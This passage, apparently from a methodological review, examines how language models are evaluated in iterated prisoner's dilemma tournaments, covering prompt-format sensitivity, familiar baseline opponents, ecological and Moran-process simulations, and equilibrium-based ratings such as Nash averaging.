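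Each model played a copy of itself and four of the baselines, all except Grudger. The figures below are changes in the cooperation rate, in percentage points. For games against the baselines, each figure is the average absolute change across the four opponents.

| Model | Sentences to list: self-play | Sentences to list: baselines | Sentences to table: self-play | Sentences to table: baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
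| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 27.1 | 1.2 | 58.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 31.5 | 14.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.7 | 7.0 | 36.0 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |

Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the instructions were in sentences and 23.0% when they were in a bulleted list. Putting the instructions in a table instead of sentences made almost no difference in self-play, so a researcher who tested only self-play would have concluded that the model played the same way in both formats. But against the four baseline opponents, its cooperation rate changed by an average of 58.9 points. A cooperation rate can't change by more than 100 points, so GPT-5.2 must have played differently against at least three of them.

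Steady cooperation between two copies can hide such a change because it doesn't test how either would treat a defector or an exploitable opponent. The average in the table doesn't show which opponents the model treated differently or whether it became more cooperative. A separate result for each baseline would show both.

Han and colleagues had five models play copies of themselves in versions of the game that differed only in the size of the payoffs, which were described as penalties. Each model played 10,000 ten-round games. Multiplying every penalty by the same number doesn't change the best move, but it substantially changed how often the models cooperated, often raising cooperation in some models and lowering it in others. The effect also depended on the language of the prompt. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish"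 than after "You are cooperative".

These results are a strong reason not to call a model cooperative or exploitative on the basis of one prompt. The baselines are still useful, but a test has to use several wordings and check which findings hold for all of them. Affonso varied the letters that stood for the moves and the order of the options, but did not test other cover stories or instructions on a large scale.

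Another reason for caution is that a profile of one model version may not describe its successor. In Affonso's tests, overall cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash.

### Familiar opponents

The standard opponents are famous and probably appear in language models' training data. A model might recognise Tit-For-Tat and repeat the textbook advice without being able to work out a reply to an unfamiliar opponent. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about studies in which models find the standard solutions to classic games. Its training method generates a new random payoff table at each step so that models can't rely on memory.

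*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) studied models in evolutionary tournaments and argues that they reason about their opponents. Its first argument is that many situations were new to the models, especially matches against other language models. This is a good argument for those matches, but not for matches against well-known baselines. The paper also argues that models trained on the same literature would play alike if they were only remembering it, yet their styles differed greatly. This evidence is weaker because differences in training could produce different styles without any reasoning.

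The paper's remaining evidence is the written explanations that models gave for their moves. These may be incomplete or produced after the decision, but work by Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube gives them some support, since in their tests changes in the model's belief about its opponent tended to come before changes in its moves. The same study suggests that recognizing an opponent's strategy isn't enough to play well against it. In one game against Tit-For-Tat, the model named the strategy early in its reasoning, then cited fear of exploitation and defected.

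Hiding the game's name makes it harder for a model to rely on recall. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), which tests open models over 100 rounds, calls the moves "blue" and "yellow", but a model may still recognize the game from its payoffs. A better check is to add opponents with no famous name, such as those in the middle of a fingerprint. If a model does well against Tit-For-Tat but badly against an opponent that plays Tit-For-Tat 80% of the time and moves at random otherwise, its skill may be limited to the textbook strategy.

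### Opponents that never learn

Tit-For-Tat and Grudger respond to an agent's moves, but none of the five baselines changes its rule to exploit a weakness. An agent could do well against all of them and still lose heavily to an opponent that adapted to its habits. For example, LLaMA 3.3 70B tends to cooperate after a defection, so an adaptive opponent could learn to defect against it.

A partial solution is to replace one classical strategy with another during a match, as Singh and colleagues did. When a cooperative opponent became a defector, the models' cooperation dropped by about 20% and then slowly recovered. Singh and colleagues present this as adaptation. But because we know the new opponent's rule is to keep defecting, we can tell that the recovery was a mistake that only lost the models points.

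Matches between language models let both sides adapt, but their results are harder to explain. If two models end in mutual defection, either could have caused it, and neither has a known best score to compare with. In the study by Ye and colleagues, moving from sentences to a list changed GPT-5.2's play more in self-play than against the baselines, while moving from sentences to a table changed it more against the baselines. Baselines are better for finding the cause of a behaviour, but only matches with adaptive opponents can show how much that behaviour matters when the other side can respond.

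## Letting the results reweight the pool

In a round robin, the organiser fixes the weight of each opponent before the first match. The results can change those weights in two ways. An ecological tournament changes them gradually by giving successful strategies more copies in the next round robin. Nash averaging and related methods calculate them directly from the equilibrium of a game in which the players choose among the strategies.

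### Shares that follow the scores

An ecological tournament repeats the round robin over many generations without adding new strategies. After each generation, the shares change by this rule:

new share = old share × strategy's average score / average score of the whole pool

Suppose each of the five baselines starts with 20% of the pool and self-play counts. Grudger averages 519.2 points and the whole pool averages 450.4, so Grudger's share becomes 20% × 519.2 / 450.4 = 23.1%. Repeating the calculation gives these shares, in percent:

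| Generation | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit-For-Tat | Grudger | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 18.6 | 19.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.8 | 26.5 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 9.3 | 30.6 | 37.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 17.7 | 0.9 | 35.7 | 45.1 | 0.5 |
| Final | 17.8 | 0 | 36.2 | 46.0 | 0 |

Always Defect does well only against Always Cooperate and Random. In the starting pool, Random alone supplies 120 of its 441.6 points. As Random disappears and the retaliating strategies multiply, Always Defect's average falls to 347 points in generation 10, when each nice baseline averages more than 590. Always Cooperate's share shrinks at first but recovers slightly once the strategies that exploit it have almost gone.

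When only nice strategies remain, they all score 600 points and the shares stop changing. Grudger ends with 27% more copies than Tit-For-Tat because it scored better against Random while Random lasted. If Tit-For-Tat had started with twice as many copies as Grudger, it would have stayed ahead.

The starting mix matters much less to how Always Defect fares. In a pool containing only Always Defect and Tit-For-Tat, Tit-For-Tat grows as long as it makes up more than 1 in 397 players. Below that share, its copies meet each other too rarely to make up for the point they lose in each match with a defector.

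### Axelrod's run and an online contest

Axelrod used this method on the entries from his second tournament, and Tit-For-Tat won again. Tesfatsion (2003) reports in *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* that the run lasted 1,000 generations, and that the number of copies of each strategy equalled the total points its copies had won in the previous generation.

Axelrod's book reports that Harrington's program, the only entry in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. Those programs then died out, and Harrington's program was extinct by generation 1,000.

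The run counters one objection to Tit-For-Tat's victory, that it might have depended on weak programs nobody would go on using. But the run is not an independent test, because it began with one copy of each of the same 63 entries, and Tit-For-Tat already had the highest average in that pool.

An online contest ranked 21 submitted strategies and Random in a round robin and in an evolutionary version, both with matches of 100 rounds. The evolutionary version started with 90 copies of each strategy. The same two programs came first and second in the round robin and after 100 generations of evolution. Always Defect and a program that behaved much like it never lost a match, yet they came last on points and died out within six generations.

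The organiser then added eleven strategies from another group of entrants. The original winner fell to about 15th in the round robin, but it still led the evolutionary version after 100 generations. After 1,000 generations, a different program made up more than two-thirds of the population. It defected from round 98 onwards, one round earlier than the previous leader, which it beat 397 to 390.

With that contest's payoffs (7 for defecting alone, 4 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection), two copies of the previous leader score 394 points each when they play each other, compared with 391 for two copies of its successor. Selection therefore favoured a program that lowered the average score as it spread. This result also depends on the entrants knowing the match length.

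### Language models against classical strategies

Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran seven evolutionary tournaments for *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Six of them started with two copies each of twelve agents: ten classical strategies, one Google model and one OpenAI model. Each tournament had five phases. Each match could end after any round, with a probability stated in the models' prompt.

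The clearest result came when that probability was 75% and matches averaged little more than one round. Google's Gemini model cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and OpenAI's in 95.7%. By the last phase, the population was 16 copies of Gemini and eight of Suspicious Tit-For-Tat, and OpenAI's model was extinct.

Defection is the best policy in such short matches, and Gemini adjusted to them. Always Defect was not among the ten classical strategies, so Gemini had little competition as a steady defector. Its growth shows how well steady defection scored in this pool, and Always Defect would probably have done about as well if it had been entered.

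When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, the most common strategy in the last phase was Win-Stay Lose-Shift in the pool with older language models and Bayesian in the pool with newer ones. Bayesian estimates which of four simple rules its opponent is playing and chooses the best reply. Payne and Alloui-Cros link the change partly to the newer Gemini, which cooperated more, leaving Win-Stay Lose-Shift less to gain. If so, this is another case where changing two entries decided the order of the others. However, they ran each tournament only once, and match lengths varied by chance, so luck could also explain the change.

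Payne and Alloui-Cros's update rule hides small differences in score. It multiplies a strategy's number of copies by the square of its relative score, then rounds to a whole number. Before the final adjustment that keeps the population at 24, a strategy with two copies gains a third only if it scores at least 12% above average, and loses one only if it scores more than 13% below. In the tournament with newer models and a 25% chance of ending, every agent kept exactly two copies through all five phases. They describe this as a remarkably stable ecosystem, but it could equally mean that no agent's score was far enough from the average to change its number of copies after rounding.

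The last tournament had a different pool, with four copies each of Gemini, Bayesian, Random, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model. Gemini cooperated in 92.5% of its moves, more than in any other run. Gemini and Bayesian finished with six copies each, Anthropic's model with five and OpenAI's with three. Since the number of agents, their identities and one of the companies all changed at once, the comparison can't show which change mattered. None of the seven tournaments started with unequal numbers of copies.

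*Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?* used a larger pool of 28 agents: twelve language models, thirteen classical strategies and three learning algorithms. It ran five phases, varying the expected match length, the randomness of the models' answers and what they could remember. Most of the models cooperated at high rates even in short matches, and only GPT-5-mini adapted well to match length. These comparisons show how the models respond to the rules, but not whether a cooperative model survived on its own merits or because so many of the other agents were cooperative models too.

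### Changing the starting mix

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the starting mix directly in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They asked two language models to write complete strategies instead of choosing each move. For each model and style of prompt, they collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and converted them into Python programs. Each agent has one of these three attitudes and draws a new strategy of that type for every match.

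The simulation is a Moran process, which changes one agent at a time:

1. Twelve agents play one another in matches of 1,000 rounds.
2. The process chooses one agent to copy, with a probability proportional to its total points.
3. The copy replaces an agent chosen at random.
4. These steps repeat until all twelve agents have the same attitude.

Willis and colleagues started some populations with four agents of each attitude and others with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral. If scores had no effect, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, so aggressive agents would take over in 33% of runs from the balanced start and 67% from the aggressive one.

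In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents, averaged here over the three prompt styles. In the runs with noise, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12 aggressive | 4 of 12, noise | 8 of 12, noise |
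|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 15 | 50 | 22 | 61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 42 | 23 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 34 | 27 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 48 | 32 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 53 | 33 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6 | 32 | 23 | 59 |
| *Starting share* | *33* | *67* | *33* | *67* |

Without noise, aggressive agents won less often than their starting share for every model, so selection worked against them. But starting with eight of them instead of four raised their success rate by 24 to 35 points. That rate differed between models by at most 14 points with the balanced start and 21 with the aggressive one. Zúñiga Bolívar calls the company that made a model the strongest correlate of the outcome, but in these figures the starting mix had a larger effect.

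The averages suggest that noise simply moves the results towards the starting shares, whereas the paper describes it as a threat that pushes populations towards aggression. Across the four newer models, aggression won 29% of noisy runs from the balanced start and 65% from the aggressive start, close to what chance alone would produce. Noise makes the three attitudes score more alike, so selection has less effect.

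One case from Willis and colleagues shows how the same strategies can be weak in one mix and competitive in another. When ChatGPT-4o wrote strategies from the standard prompt, its aggressive ones averaged 1.81 points a round against each other, while cooperative ones averaged 1.55 against them. Against cooperative opponents, the averages were 2.09 and 3.00. Adding up an agent's average points per round over its eleven matches gives these totals:

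| Starting mix | Aggressive | Cooperative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 22.83 | 27.16 | 27.13 |
| Eight aggressive | 21.37 | 21.38 | 21.37 |

From the balanced start, aggressive agents were well behind and won only 14% of runs. When the pool started with eight aggressive agents, the three totals were almost identical, and aggressive agents won 66% of runs, close to their starting share.

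Starting numbers matter even when aggression is worse against every kind of opponent. Aggression was worse in this way among the strategies that ChatGPT-4o had criticised and rewritten, yet it still won 49% of runs that started with eight aggressive agents out of twelve, compared with 19% of runs that started with four. In a population this small, a few lucky replacements can eliminate a better strategy.

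Willis and colleagues converted every strategy to code with ChatGPT-4o, but Zúñiga Bolívar's study of newer models used a converter from each model's own company. The differences it found between companies may therefore partly reflect coding ability. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) corrected this by using one converter for models from four Chinese companies, and the models still differed. From the balanced start with the standard prompt and no noise, aggression won between 1% of runs (Qwen3-Max) and 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro).

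Both of these 2026 papers also count the conditions in which cooperative agents won more runs than agents with either other attitude. This count is less informative because cooperative and neutral strategies behaved almost identically in most conditions, so which of them won was often luck. In *Not a Monolith*, converting some of the strategies with a different program raised the count from six of the twelve conditions to nine.

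Population size and the way strategies spread may also matter. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that a later study by Willis and colleagues, which used hundreds of agents and cultural evolution, found that newer models made outcomes worse for the group. Nobody has yet established which difference between the two designs explains this.

### When new strategies can keep arriving

All the simulations so far can only change the shares of the strategies they started with, apart from one run in which Payne and Alloui-Cros kept reintroducing Random. If mutation keeps introducing new strategies, the starting mix matters less in the long run, but there may be no lasting winner. García and van Veelen (2018) explain in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that when the game is likely enough to continue, no strategy can resist every indirect invasion, a takeover that depends on an intermediate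 strategy.

Their example starts with a population that plays only Tit-For-Tat. A single Always Defect would score badly there. But Always Cooperate scores exactly as well as Tit-For-Tat when neither meets a defector, so selection doesn't stop its share from drifting upwards. Once Always Cooperate is common enough, Always Defect can invade. With 200-round matches and the usual payoffs, this happens when Always Cooperate makes up just under half the population, because

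1,000a + 204(1 − a) > 600

when its share a is above 49.7%.

Cooperation can return in the same way. Suspicious Tit-For-Tat never cooperates with Always Defect, so it can drift into a population of defectors without losing points. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent can now establish lasting cooperation with Suspicious Tit-For-Tat. Ordinary Tit-For-Tat could not, because the two would take turns defecting.

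García and van Veelen proved in earlier work that every equilibrium of the repeated game has such a way out, however complex its strategies are. They then checked the theory in simulations with 512 or 1,024 agents and no limit on strategy complexity. Every agent started as Always Defect, and the populations then cycled between cooperation and defection.

Some strategies can still do better than others under this result, and cooperation can last, since a population can stay near one equilibrium for a long time before the right mutants arrive. García and van Veelen argue that the amount of cooperation depends largely on which mutations occur and how often. The simulation's designer therefore still influences the result, by choosing how new strategies arise instead of which ones are entered at the start.

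### Weights from an equilibrium

Nash averaging does not use generations. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate it with three agents, A, B and C. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, so no agent is better than the others. Adding a second copy of C makes B look best and A look worst in a plain average, because B beats both copies and A loses to both.

The weights come from the equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick an agent. Here each player chooses A, B and C, each with probability 1/3. After C is duplicated, the probabilities are 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for each copy. All the agents still get the same rating. If a game has several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly, which is always unique.

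A second version rates agents on a set of tasks, with one player picking agents to maximize the score and the other picking tasks to minimize it. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games. Several programs had a higher unweighted average than the human, but the human tied for first under the equilibrium weights. They concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs of the time.

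This version also works for the five baselines if the opponents count as tasks. The player who picks opponents should always pick Always Defect, because no baseline can score more than 200 points against it. The player who picks agents should then pick Always Defect too, because it is the only one that scores the full 200 and it never scores less against anyone else. All the weight therefore falls on a single opponent. The table compares the resulting ratings with those from other weights:

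| Baseline | Equal weights | Final ecological shares | Equilibrium weights | Equilibrium weights, Always Defect withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 420.0 | 600 | 0 | 300 |
| Always Defect | 441.6 | 346 | **200** | – |
| Tit-For-Tat | 489.7 | 600 | 199 | 449.25 |
| Grudger | **519.2** | 600 | 199 | **597** |
| Random | 381.8 | 355 | 100 | 450 |

Equilibrium ratings can be unaffected by duplicates and still depend heavily on which distinct strategies are in the pool. A thousand extra copies of Always Cooperate would not change the ratings, but withdrawing Always Defect changes them completely, because all the weight moves to Random, which then rates slightly above Tit-For-Tat.

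Each baseline's equilibrium rating is its worst-case score, so a one-point lead against a single opponent is enough to put Always Defect first. Rating by worst case suits a game like chess, where opponents want to do the most damage, better than it suits the prisoner's dilemma. Weighting by ecological shares is almost the opposite, because it counts only opponents that survive, and it puts Always Defect last. Equal weighting assumes that the organiser's list is a fair sample of the opponents a player will meet.

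The agent-against-agent version also ranks Always Defect first when applied to the differences between the two players' scores, because Always Defect outscores each of the other four baselines on average.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging takes an adversarial view and removes control from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer other weights. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes a similar objection and leaves out methods that ignore copies of tasks, because they offer no way to make an important task count for more. A tournament organiser using such a method could not give common opponents more weight than rare ones.

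### Ratings for games that are not zero-sum

Treating opponents as adversaries makes the rating game zero-sum. Without that assumption, the prisoner's dilemma can have many separate equilibria that give different ratings, with no obvious way to choose among them. Adding a copy of a strategy may also change which equilibrium a selection rule picks.

Marris and colleagues avoid the problem by using a broader concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium. A coordinator draws a strategy for each player, and one player's draw may depend on the other's. The arrangement is an equilibrium if neither player could do better on average by committing to one fixed strategy before the draw. A strategy's deviation rating is the average change in score from committing to it, which is never above zero at an equilibrium. Among all the equilibria, they choose those that make the highest rating as low as possible,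 then repeat this for the strategies that are still unrated. The resulting ratings are unique even when several equilibria qualify.

For the five baselines, the coordinator gives both players Grudger about 34% of the time. Otherwise one player, chosen by a coin flip, gets Always Defect and the other gets Always Cooperate. Each player averages 533.6 points. The deviation ratings are:

| Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit-For-Tat | Grudger | Random |
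|---|---|---|---|---|
| −132.8 | −66.7 | −66.7 | −66.7 | −198.9 |

Always Defect now ties with the two reciprocating strategies instead of winning. It still does this well because the coordinator pairs players with Always Cooperate a third of the time, and few people would expect to meet it that often. Allowing for shared interests has removed the assumption that the opponent is hostile, but the new weights still describe a rather unusual population.

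Other methods combine the two approaches. α-Rank, which Marris and colleagues discuss as an alternative, rates a strategy by its long-run share in a process that moves between strategies, much as an evolving population does. *CoopEval* (2026) reports several ratings for the same matches between language models: average payoffs, payoffs after a simulated society has adapted, and deviation ratings. In the unmodified social dilemmas, every model defected throughout, so there was no cooperation for adaptation to increase. When the researchers added mechanisms designed to sustain cooperation, adaptation made cooperation more common.
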